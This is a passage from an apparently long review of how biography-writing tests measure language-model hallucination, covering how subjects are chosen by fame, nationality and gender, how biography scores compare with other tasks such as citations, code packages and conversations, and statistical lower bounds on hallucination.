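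Researchers sometimes use only part of an existing list. *KARLA* (2026), which tests a way of connecting a model to a knowledge base, uses the first 100 FActScore names and a deliberately hard selection of 1,399 rarely viewed subjects from PopQA. A model could score well on the first list and poorly on the second without any change in what it knows.

Very short lists can mislead in another way. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) included a set of 20 biographical items in its tests of seven small models. Pythia-1.4B got all 20 right, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is about five times larger, got 18. On 500 trivia questions, however, Qwen was roughly twice as accurate as Pythia. Roy and colleagues suspected that Pythia had seen the biographical material in training and drew no conclusions from the set.

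Min and colleagues checked how much their rankings depended on the sample of names. They repeatedly drew random subsets of 40, 100 and 200 names from their list of 500 and rescored twelve models and the human writers on each. The scores varied little and the order mostly stayed the same, so even 100 names were usually enough. But every subset had the same even mix of fame and nationality as the full list, so the check doesn't show whether the results would hold for a list made up mostly of celebrities.

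### Measuring fame

Researchers who report results by fame need a way to measure it. Wikipedia page views are the most popular measure because they are public and easy to collect. But they record how often people look someone up, while a model's knowledge depends on the text it was trained on. A person who became famous last month may have millions of views but hardly appear in the training text.

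Counting mentions in the training text avoids this problem, but most companies keep that text secret, and the counting takes a lot of work. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. Indexing 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) took seven days on 16 large computers. They then counted mentions of 5,000 randomly chosen people, kept the 200 with the fewest and the 200 with the most, and compared the counts with page views.

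Mozafari and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put people in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was 0.82 for all 400 people, 0.56 within the 200 most mentioned and 0.003 within the 200 least mentioned. The 0.82 is weak evidence for page views because the sample left out everyone in the middle, and almost any sensible measure can tell the most mentioned people from the least mentioned.

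Some of that collapse is expected, because people who all have very few mentions are hard to rank meaningfully. Page views can still separate a head of state from a minor botanist, but they may be useless for telling which of two minor botanists appears more often in a model's training data.

A third measure is the probability the model assigns to a person's name, on the theory that names that appear often in its training text will be more probable. (This is usually measured as perplexity, which is low for familiar names.) *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared the average probability of names with page views for 22 models and found correlations from 0.51 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.70. The measure doesn't require access to the training text, but it is misleading for people with common names. An obscure person called John Taylor has a very probable name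 because thousands of other people have been called John or Taylor.

Researchers can also ask the model which of two people is better known. In the OLMo study, the resulting order agreed with the mention counts slightly better than page views did over all 400 people, with correlations of 0.82 for the smaller model and 0.84 for the larger. For the 200 rarest people, the correlation was only about 0.14, so the model's ranking is not much of an improvement over page views for them. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the agreement persists among rare subjects, where page views fail, but the results support this for products, with correlations of about 0.5, and not for people.

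Article length is another option because it tends to reflect the subject's importance, but one enthusiast could write 5,000 words about Maren Tolvik, the invented botanist, without making anyone else look Tolvik up. Length also directly affects the checking, because a longer article can support more of what a model writes.

Even studies that use similar measures set different boundaries. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a November study of English and Chinese, sorted subjects from Chinese Wikipedia by their average monthly page views over three years.

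| Study | Measure of fame | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Page views or mentions in Wikipedia, whichever is larger | Below 100 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Average monthly page views | Below 1,000 |
| Giordano and Razniewski | Statements on Wikidata | Below 20 |
| Mozafari and colleagues | Mentions in the training text | Lowest 200 of 5,000 |

"Rare" therefore means different things in different papers. The same model might do well on rare subjects in one study and badly on those in another.

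### A research finding that may depend on the names

The choice of people can affect conclusions about methods as well as scores. In 2023, Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT, a way to detect hallucinations without reference text. It has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers. If a detail appears in most of them, the method treats it as reliable, and if the answers disagree, it treats the detail as a probable invention. The researchers reported that this worked nearly as well as checking against retrieved documents. That would be very convenient, since the method needs no Wikipedia article.

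Min and colleagues tried a version of the method on their own set of biographies and got a different result. They scored each checker by F1, which combines the share of unsupported statements it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. On InstructGPT's biographies, self-checking scored 66.0 and the best method with retrieval scored 83.2. On ChatGPT's, the scores were 48.4 and 70.5. Self-checking did worse on both sets than calling every statement unsupported, which would have scored 71.4 on InstructGPT's biographies and 58.3 on ChatGPT's.

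They suggest that the SelfCheckGPT data contained better-known people. This is plausible because Manakul and colleagues chose their 238 people only from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, the collection of Wikipedia biographies described earlier, to avoid obscure subjects.

Min and colleagues give an example of self-checking failing on someone less well known. A model wrote that the architect Samuel Oboh was Nigerian, whereas Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. The statement passed the self-check, which Min and colleagues attribute to a strong association in the model between the name and the nationality. If a model makes the same guess from a name every time, its answers will agree even when they are wrong. A model has less need to guess about a very famous person, so agreement is better evidence that a detail is true.

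The two studies differed in method as well as in the fame of their subjects. Min and colleagues replaced the original method of comparing answers with one that asks a language model, and they judged atomic facts, while Manakul and colleagues judged whole sentences. Either change could have affected the results. Someone could settle this by running both kinds of checker on the same biographies and comparing them within each of the fame bands that Min and colleagues already had. Until then, it is safest to assume that self-checking may work for celebrities and not to rely on it for obscure people.

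### Nationality, language and gender

Fame is the easiest difference between people to measure, but where they come from can also affect the score. *Multi-FAct* (2024), by Shafayat and colleagues, applied the FActScore method in nine languages. Models wrote more facts in English than in the other languages, and their English facts were more accurate. They were also more accurate about subjects from Western countries. More recently, *The Chronicles of RiDiC* tested models on subjects including rivers and cars and found no clear geographic bias. Newer models may have improved, or the bias may be weaker for these subjects than for people.

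Nationality is hard to separate from fame because most measures of fame depend on Wikipedia in one language. A poet may be famous in Peru but have an English article that gets few views. A researcher who uses English page views will put the poet in the same band as a minor Canadian politician, although the model may have been trained on a lot of Spanish text about the poet. If the model then writes a good biography of the poet, it will look unusually strong on obscure Peruvians, or biased against them if the short English article doesn't support what the biography says.

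Qiu and colleagues chose their subjects differently for Chinese and English. For Chinese, they drew 90 subjects, with equal numbers from groups with fewer than 1,000 monthly page views, between 1,000 and 100,000, and more than 100,000. For English, they reused biographies from an existing dataset. This was reasonable for studying which kinds of detail models get wrong, and they found that numbers and dates were especially error-prone. But comparing error rates between the two languages also means comparing two different selections of subjects. Qiu and colleagues don't report accuracy for each page-view group, so the Chinese results can't show how much fame mattered.

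Evidence on gender is thinner. *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024) tested OpenAI models on requests for factual information about notable people. It found differences between men and women in GPT-3.5's answers. The differences were smaller in GPT-4's and appeared mainly in which requests the model declined. An average can hide such a difference. If women make up 20% of a list and a model is 10 points less accurate about them than about men, its overall score is only 2 points below its score for men.

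Liu and Wu studied a more technical consequence, which concerns confidence scores. These scores estimate how likely each statement in a biography is to be true, and they are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the statements with a confidence of 80% are correct. Liu and Wu measured calibration in 77 overlapping subgroups that they built from Wikidata attributes such as gender. After a standard adjustment, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy for Llama 2 was about 1.5 percentage points over the whole list, but about 24 points in the worst subgroup. When Liu and Wu included subgroup membership in the adjustment, the worst gap fell to about 8 points. (The paper gives squared errors, and these figures are their square roots.)

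The worst of 77 subgroups will always look bad partly by chance, especially if it is small. The study also used small models from 2023. Its result concerns confidence scores, so it doesn't show that the models made more errors about any particular group. But it does mean a developer can't assume that a safeguard that works on average over a list of names will work equally well for everyone on it.

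### Reporting each group separately

Supporters of biography tests answer most of this criticism by pointing out that a researcher can group people by how famous they are, sample enough names from each group and publish a separate score for each. Readers can then calculate an average for whatever mix they care about. A company whose customers mostly ask about celebrities would give the most famous group a large weight, while a local history society would give more weight to the least famous. Both could also see whether two models rank differently from one group to another.

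Min and colleagues already did part of this when they sampled people by fame and plotted precision for each level of fame. Most people who cite the paper quote only the averages. The critics are right about the averages, but their objection doesn't show that asking for biographies is a bad way to test a model. PopQA and Head-to-Tail would have the same problem if their users reported a single number.

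Separate scores require longer lists. Suppose that the scores of individual biographies within a band have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess but not an extreme one. With 183 people in five bands, each band has about 37 people, and its score has a margin of error of about ±10 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 80% to 16% but not to distinguish two similar models. Dividing the list by region as well leaves about nine people in each combination, with a margin of about ±20 points. Reducing the margin for each band to ±5 points would take about 140 people per band, or 700 in total. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography for checking by hand, and at that rate 700 biographies would cost $2,800 for each model.

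Page views are a weak measure of fame for the least-known people, which suggests using only a few broad bands. It would also help if researchers published each person's name and fame figures, so that others could later regroup the results with a better measure. This would take almost no effort, and it would let readers check whether "rare" refers to the same kind of person in two papers.

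## The case that biographies cover only one kind of knowledge

Separate scores for each level of fame show how accurately a model writes about film stars and about minor botanists, but not whether it will explain a disease correctly or recommend a software package that doesn't exist. Some critics therefore object when researchers treat biography scores as a measure of hallucination in general.

### What a biography prompt leaves out

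Most statements in a biography connect a person with a date, a place, a job or a piece of work. Explanations need longer statements because they connect one event with another. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) compared 200 statements from Min and colleagues' biographies with 200 from GPT-4's answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The biography statements averaged 7 words and the explanatory ones 12. Some of the difference probably comes from how the text was split into statements, since Song and colleagues' method keeps details of time and place within a statement, while Min and colleagues' method tends to separate them.

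Some explanatory claims lose the explanation when they are split into separate facts. One of Song and colleagues' examples is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Records can confirm both the victory and the reputation without establishing that the victory strengthened the reputation. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 Arabic answers with the errors marked, has a separate category for wrong causes, effects and motives.

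Procedures depend on order as well as facts. Instructions for changing a tire can put the driver in danger if the steps are in the wrong order, even when each step is correct. Biography prompts don't call for instructions, so they don't test whether a model can put steps in the right order.

Language models make errors about obscure people, such as minor botanists, because their training data contains very little about them. Popular misconceptions cause errors for almost the opposite reason. The training data probably repeats thousands of times the false claim that people use only 10% of their brains, and more text like that wouldn't make a model more accurate.

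Users are likely to act on the citations and software package names that a model gives them. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a marketing technique and received one called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The citation named a real journal and authors whose names resemble those of real researchers, but the paper does not exist. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, give the example of a command to install "pandas-pro", an invented package with a name similar to that of the real package pandas. A programmer who runs that command will usually get an error message, but an attacker could publish harmful code under the invented name and wait for someone to install it.

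A question can also contain a false assumption, but a biography prompt assumes only that the person exists. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked models about a supposedly famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born.

Closed-book biographies also don't test whether a model is faithful to a document it is given. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements in news summaries by the better models and found that 83% misreported something in the article, while 17% brought in a fact from outside. Even a model with perfect knowledge of the world could misreport an article.

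Finally, a biography prompt tests a single answer, so it can't show whether errors recur later in a conversation. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations and found that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer came back in later ones. A model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own mistakes.

### From facts to names

Biography prompts such as "Tell me a bio of Maren Tolvik" test whether a model can give facts about a named person, but people often have the facts and want the name, as in "Which botanist wrote a guide to the plants of Svalbard?" A model that does well on the first kind of question may fail on the second. In the usual example, repeated in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), models could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's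 son.

Berglund and colleagues documented this weakness, known as the reversal curse. A likely cause is that models are trained to predict the next word. If the son's name nearly always comes before the mother's in the training text, the model is often trained to predict her name from his but almost never his from hers.

The weakness has shrunk in large models but has not gone away. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly recalled 82.9% of the facts they tested when asked in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. Twelve of their 13 models did worse in reverse. The gap disappeared when the models only had to pick the right answer from a list. In that format, nine did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The models had evidently stored the connection but had trouble producing the name unaided.

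Developers can reduce the problem through training. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied several other training methods that help and found little sign that the models had learned one fact usable in both directions. The models seemed to store the forward and reverse versions separately. If so, an accurate biography is weak evidence that a model can identify the same person from a description.

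This omission matters because it hides a harmful kind of mistake. When asked "Which senator went to prison for fraud?", a model can attribute a real crime to an innocent person. No biography prompt would reveal this mistake, because the prompt supplies the name and any mistake is in the details about that person.

### Sixteen models on six subjects

Biographies might still be a good test if models that do well on them also do well on other prompts. Song and colleagues gave 16 models the same six sets of 50 prompts. One set asked for biographies. The others were questions from the explanation forum, questions from a history forum, passages from recent nonfiction books for the model to continue, prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online, and questions from LongFact, a collection that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. LongFact questions ask for long answers about particular objects, such as a place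 or an organization, or about broad concepts.

They scored each answer with F1@K, which Wei and colleagues had introduced with LongFact. Let C be the number of claims in an answer, S the number that are supported, and K the number of supported claims that counts as full recall. Then

precision P = S ÷ C,

recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K,

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported.

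Song and colleagues set K for each subject to the median number of claims per answer across all the models, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for the shared user prompts. The earlier Tolvik biography, with four supported statements and a precision of 67%, has a recall of 4 ÷ 26, or 15%, and an F1@26 of 25%. An answer with 26 supported statements out of 39 would have the same precision, but its recall would be 100% and its F1@26 would be 80%. The score therefore rewards length as well as accuracy, but recall stops rising once an answer has K supported statements.

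The table shows six of the 16 models.

| Model | LongFact | Biographies | Explanations | History | Books | User prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 56.7 | 71.7 | 61.4 | 70.9 | 51.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.6 | 52.7 | 63.4 | 49.8 | 66.4 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 78.0 | 47.6 | 64.9 | 51.1 | 58.0 | 51.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (version 1106) | 64.7 | 38.1 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 32.5 | 42.1 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 70.3 | 14.1 | 57.9 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 49.2 |
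| Gemma-2B | 60.7 | 4.6 | 28.8 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

A model's score on biographies is clearly not a reliable estimate of its score on other subjects. GPT-4o scored 30 points lower on biographies than on LongFact, and Gemma-2B scored 56 points lower, so a researcher can't apply a fixed correction. The gap may be due to the obscurity of the people rather than to biography as a subject. Min and colleagues deliberately included many obscure people, whereas LongFact mostly covers well-documented topics. LongFact-style questions about minor villages might have been just as hard as the biographies.

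Biographies do better at ranking models. Song and colleagues stress that a model's score on one subject need not predict its score on another. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The ranking on biographies had a tau of 0.83 with the ranking on the average of all six subjects, which means that the two agreed on about 110 of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 models. No other subject had a higher tau.

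That comparison makes biographies look better than they should, because they are part of the average. They also affect the average more than the other subjects do, since the best and worst models are 52 points apart on biographies and between 27 and 46 points apart elsewhere. If each subject is compared only with the average of the other five, the published scores give a tau of 0.82 for explanations, 0.77 for biographies, 0.75 for LongFact, 0.70 for history, 0.68 for books and 0.56 for user prompts. Biographies are a reasonable choice for a researcher who wants to rank models and can run only one test, but explanations would have been slightly better.

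Agreement between biographies and the shared user prompts, the set closest to ordinary use, is much weaker, at 0.39. Much of the disagreement is probably chance, because there were only 50 of these prompts and 11 of the 16 models scored between 48 and 55 on them. The answers also differed, with GPT-4 making about two checkable claims per sentence in biographies and fewer than one per sentence in replies to users.

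The table contains one exception to the general agreement. GPT-3.5 beat the tiny Qwen model by 24 points on biographies but lost to it on all five other subjects, so anyone who compared them on biographies alone would have picked the wrong model for most other purposes. Length explains some of this, because that version of GPT-3.5 wrote answers about half as long as an earlier version's, and short answers lose recall. But short answers should have hurt it on biographies too. A more likely reason Qwen did so badly on biographies is that its 1.8 billion parameters hold few facts about individuals, while answering a forum question about why the sky is blue takes knowledge that appears throughout the training text.

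### Names that users mention

Researchers can also keep the form of the biography prompt and change its subjects. In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took about 7,900 names of people, places, companies, video games, medicines and programming tools from a million real conversations with chatbots. They asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each and checked the statements against web pages. For 52% of the names, those pages included no Wikipedia article, so Wikipedia, FActScore's usual knowledge source, would have been no use for checking them.

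Zhao and colleagues report factual precision separately for the five largest categories.

| Model | People | Culture | Geography | Computing | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94.4% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.1% | 92.6% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.1% | 79.0% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 81.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 81.6% |

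People were the hardest of the five categories for 13 of the 15 models. This category also separated the models best, with scores from 59% to 94%, compared with 85% to 94% for computing. A developer who wants to see differences between models therefore has good reason to ask about people. The models' ranking on people also agreed fairly well with their ranking on the average of the other four categories, with 88 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order.

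Claude 3 Haiku scored highest on people but also declined most often, answering only 73% of all prompts. On the 5,891 names that all five leading models answered, GPT-4o scored 95.1% and Haiku 93.7%, so Haiku's lead came from declining harder names.

The results don't establish that people are an inherently harder subject. The geographical names include Nigeria and Sichuan Province, which appear often in any model's training data, whereas the people include some whom hardly anyone has written about. All eight models that Zhao and colleagues examined on this point were less accurate about names without a Wikipedia article. Every prompt also supplies a name and asks for facts, as in the biography test. The results support using biographies as a guide to how well a model describes other named things, but they provide no evidence about explanations or instructions.

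### Nine tasks, nine error rates

Ravichander and colleagues moved further from the biography format by giving 14 models 10,923 prompts across nine tasks, including biographies of 682 people from the FActScore data. The table shows the share of statements or items that were unsupported, counting only prompts the model answered.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
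| Summarize a news article | 3% | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Choose packages for a program | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Simplify a text | 5% | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| Write a biography | 13% | 17% | 35% | 62% |
| Find references for a false claim | 33% | 62% | 56% | 75% |
| Count and list items that meet a condition | 63% | 66% | 69% | 87% |
| List more items than exist | 65% | 68% | 74% | 85% |
| Answer yes or no and justify it | 86% | 83% | 87% | 87% |

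The ninth task was about meetings that could not have happened. GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B never responded as if such a meeting had taken place, but GPT-3.5 did so for 4% of the prompts and OLMo for 66%.

GPT-4's error rate thus ran from 3% to 86%, with biographies near the middle. The order of difficulty also depends on the material. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) combines answers from six datasets in which people had marked the errors. Its hallucination rate is 0.227 for biographies, 0.294 for summaries and about 0.04 for questions about a supplied text. Summaries are therefore harder than biographies in *SHAM-Bench*, but much easier in Ravichander and colleagues' results. The tasks in *SHAM-Bench* came from different datasets, so neither result shows whether summaries are generally harder than biographies.

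Ravichander and colleagues also compared how models rank across tasks, using a score that gives no credit for refusing a prompt that has an answer. They found that rankings on biographies correlate positively with rankings on other tasks but don't predict them perfectly. In their published scores, 81 of the 91 pairs of models rank in the same order on biographies and on the counting task. The figure is 71 for simplifying texts and only 34 for the yes-or-no questions, which is fewer than expected by chance.

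The last figure reflects how the questions were written more than it reflects anything about biographies. One set asked whether a number was prime, and the right answer was always yes. The other two asked whether a senator with a certain background existed and whether a series of flights connected two cities, and the right answer was always no. A model that usually answered "no" would have done well on two of the three sets without knowing anything. RedPajama 3B, one of the weakest models on biographies, did best on these questions.

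The package results also need careful interpretation. All 14 models invented packages at a rate of 7% or less, so this task barely separates them. Ravichander and colleagues also searched large collections of web text for the package names that eight of the models invented, and found between 38% and 72% of them. Some were files in one programmer's project, which the models had mistaken for packages that anyone could install. Unlike a made-up birthday, this mistake comes from misunderstanding real text, so it is unlikely to show up as a low biography score.

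### GPT-5 on biographies and in conversation

In August 2025 OpenAI published results for the same models on biographies and in real conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an earlier OpenAI model, o3, listed the claims in each biography or LongFact answer and checked them with web search. For the conversations, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT traffic and a grading model with web access. The table shows the error rates that OpenAI measured without search, on biographies with search, and in conversations.

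| Model | LongFact concepts, no search | LongFact objects, no search | Biographies, no search | Biographies, search | Conversations, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | Not reported | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | Not reported | 12.9% |

Without search, biographies were the hardest of the three tests for every model, and the only one on which three of the four models had clearly different results. The figures are also fairly repeatable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives closed-book biography error rates of 2.8% for GPT-5 and 23.5% for o3, both within one percentage point of those in the table.

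With search, gpt-5-thinking's error rate on the biography test fell to 1.0%, close to its rates of 0.7% and 0.8% on the two halves of LongFact. But 4.5% of its claims in conversations were wrong, also with search available. The grading methods differed, so the biography and conversation rates can't be compared precisely, but 1% would have been far too low an estimate of errors in ordinary use.

The models also ranked differently. On closed-book biographies, o3 made more than four times as many errors as GPT-4o, but in conversations the two were nearly equal, at 12.7% and 12.9%. The newer gpt-5-main was slightly worse than GPT-4o on biographies and clearly better in conversations. Search probably explains much of the difference, since it cut o3's error rate on biographies from 24.2% to 5.7%, and most ChatGPT users have search available. Closed-book biographies are the wrong test of how a chatbot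 performs with search. They are more relevant to software developers, who, as OpenAI points out, often use its models without browsing.

OpenAI's conversation results also include the share of answers with at least one major error, which biographies don't provide. Wrong claims matter more if they are concentrated in a few answers or concern the main point. The share was 22.0% for o3 and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, although both gave between seven and eight correct claims per answer.

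### Questions that need a source

A model that scores very well on biographies can still score very badly when it has to name its sources. Fan and colleagues tested this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions from a second model that played the user. In the first three subjects, the tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims, and a claim counted as hallucinated if the source was wrong or didn't support it. In programming, an answer failed if it contained even one invented package or function.

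In Fan and colleagues' study, GPT-5-thinking, which had a 3.7% error rate on OpenAI's biographies, failed on 46.9% of claims about legal cases, 87.3% about research and 83.8% about medical guidelines. In programming, 41.2% of its answers failed. The best system in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average failure rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. The study's medical questions come closest of any of these tests to checking procedures, and the results look alarming at first.

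Most of the failures, however, were probably not false statements about medicine or research. When GPT-5.2-thinking answered the research questions without search, 28.1% of its claims had a bad reference, while 73.8% contained something that the cited source didn't support. Such a claim may be true but cite the wrong source. Biographies would also do badly by that standard if the model had to cite a page for every birthday from memory. The 3.7% and the 83.8% measure different things, so the large gap between them mainly shows that neither is "the hallucination rate" of GPT-5.

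Errors don't always build up over a conversation. Longer conversations raised the failure rate where the model had to cite sources but lowered it in programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement in programming to narrower questions, since users tend to start by asking for a whole program and end by asking about one function.

### Rare papers are like rare people

Models make more mistakes about things that few people write about, and this finding from biography tests does carry over to other subjects. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions on art, geography, history, science and research papers. Some were about invented items and others about real but obscure ones, such as works by minor artists in local galleries. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. The subject seemed to make little difference. It also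 made only a modest difference in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, where 35% of history answers contained an error, compared with 46% to 50% for science, geography and Islamic knowledge.

The most thorough evidence concerns research papers, whose fame is easy to measure by citation count. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight fields and asked for the authors. They pooled the true names with the model's names and defined the error rate as the share of the pool that appeared on only one of the two lists. If the true authors are A, B and C and the model answers A and D, three of the four names are on only one list, so the error rate is 75%.

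Every model had an error rate above 98% on papers with at most two citations. On the most cited papers, the rate was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More cited papers had lower error rates in all eight fields. After Zhong and colleagues controlled for the number of authors, title length, year and field, the odds of an error still fell by about a third with each doubling of a paper's citations.

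Those rates overstate what a user would see, because the prompt gave the models no way to decline. The models also invented co-authors, giving 2.5 names on average for papers with a single author. But the drop in accuracy from famous papers to obscure ones looks much like the drop from famous people to obscure ones. As with people, the average score depends on which papers are chosen. In Zhong and colleagues' full collection of 1.92 million papers, 37% had at most two citations, so the models would score very badly on a random sample.

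Smaller studies with different designs support this. Niimi had GPT-4.1 recommend 100 computer science papers and checked each by hand. Among the 81 that existed, the details were more accurate for papers with more citations (a correlation of 0.75), and were almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. The sample was small and came from one field, and the model chose the papers itself.

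In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had ten models choose what to cite in four fields, then searched three scholarly databases for the resulting 69,557 citations. The share classed as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work, which fits the idea that older, much-cited papers are easier for models to memorize. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, since eight of the 75 supposedly invented citations that were checked turned out to be real.

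Newer models did not always do better. Haiku 4.5 invented a larger share of its citations than Haiku 3.5, which invented 48.8%. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, an excerpt from a *Nature* article, reports that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access, about half as many as GPT-4o.

Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. A developer who wants to know whether a model makes up papers has to ask it for papers, because the fault won't appear in a biography, even one of an obscure person.

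## Whether a shortage of text explains the errors

Models make more errors about obscure people, and the obvious explanation is that the training text contains less about them. If that is the whole explanation, a biography test mainly measures how much a model has memorized, but if there are other causes, the test can also expose faults that affect other subjects.

### A floor under the error rate

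The first argument for the simple explanation is statistical. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Merkel's three times, and those of three minor botanists once each. Three of the ten mentions, or 30%, are of birthdays that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, takes this share as the chance that the next mention from the same source will be of a birthday that has not appeared before. If new people are still appearing at the end of a sample, the source probably contains many others who have not appeared yet.

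Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower limit on hallucination. A model that imitates its training text will state new people's birthdays about as often as the text would if it continued, and it can only guess the dates. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

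error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that exactly one example answers, divided by N. W is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/W, δ is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text.

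Suppose that a training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and that 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.20, and

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ.

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this example, so the 18% lower bound could not be raised much. But with only 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 0.90, so the formula gives no useful limit.

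The proof assumes that every training example is true, that each right answer is random and so can't be inferred from the rest of the text, and that people come up in questions as often as they do in the training text. The floor is high only if δ is small, as it usually is for a base model, which has been through pretraining only. As long as δ is not zero, training can still improve the model's predictions by scaling some probabilities up or down.

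Later training, such as reinforcement learning, can remove that last condition. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be very badly calibrated as a model of language.

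Even for base models, the formula works better as a lower bound than as a prediction. According to *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an attempt to treat the 2023 version as an equation failed because the weights of its terms varied widely with the model and the data. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one of the terms subtracted in the 2023 version grows with the amount of training text until the lower bound disappears, unless unseen facts are about equally probable.

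### Why the floor does not explain low biography scores

In the formula, s is a share of statements, not of people. The two are easy to confuse, which matters for biography tests. Suppose the other 80 million statements in the example concern 2 million well-known people, with 40 mentions each. Then 20 million of the 22 million people, or 91%, appear only once, but the floor is still 18%. That floor assumes that users ask about each well-known person 40 times as often as about each obscure one. FActScore's list has equal numbers of people from each band of fame, so a researcher can't use the formula to predict a score on it.

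The floor also concerns people missing from the training text. People mentioned once only help to estimate how many are missing. A model with a perfect memory would get the birthdays of everyone mentioned once right, but it would still reach the floor by guessing the birthdays of the missing people.

Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that usually appear several times in its training data. Their example was the titles of articles and books, since even an uncited paper will be on its authors' CVs and in several indexes. They suggested that models invent references for some other reason, such as having too few parameters to store everything.

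Everyone on FActScore's list has a Wikipedia article, and developers nearly always include Wikipedia in the training text. ChatGPT could have scored 100% on the most obscure group of people by repeating those articles, but it scored 16%. The facts were very probably in its training text, so it must have failed to store them or to produce them when asked.

### What models learn from invented people

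Researchers can't easily study that failure in a commercial model, because they don't know exactly what its training text contained. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a unique name and a biography with one sentence for each of six facts, such as a birthday or an employer. They trained small models on everyone's biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them with questions about the other half.

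The amount of information about each person stayed the same, but the researchers varied how many ways the training text expressed it.

| Training text about each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in the usual order | 9.7% |
| Five differently worded biographies, usual order | 41% |
| One set of sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, random order | 96.6% |

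A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about them. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, also failed, even after going through the same biographies 1,350 times.

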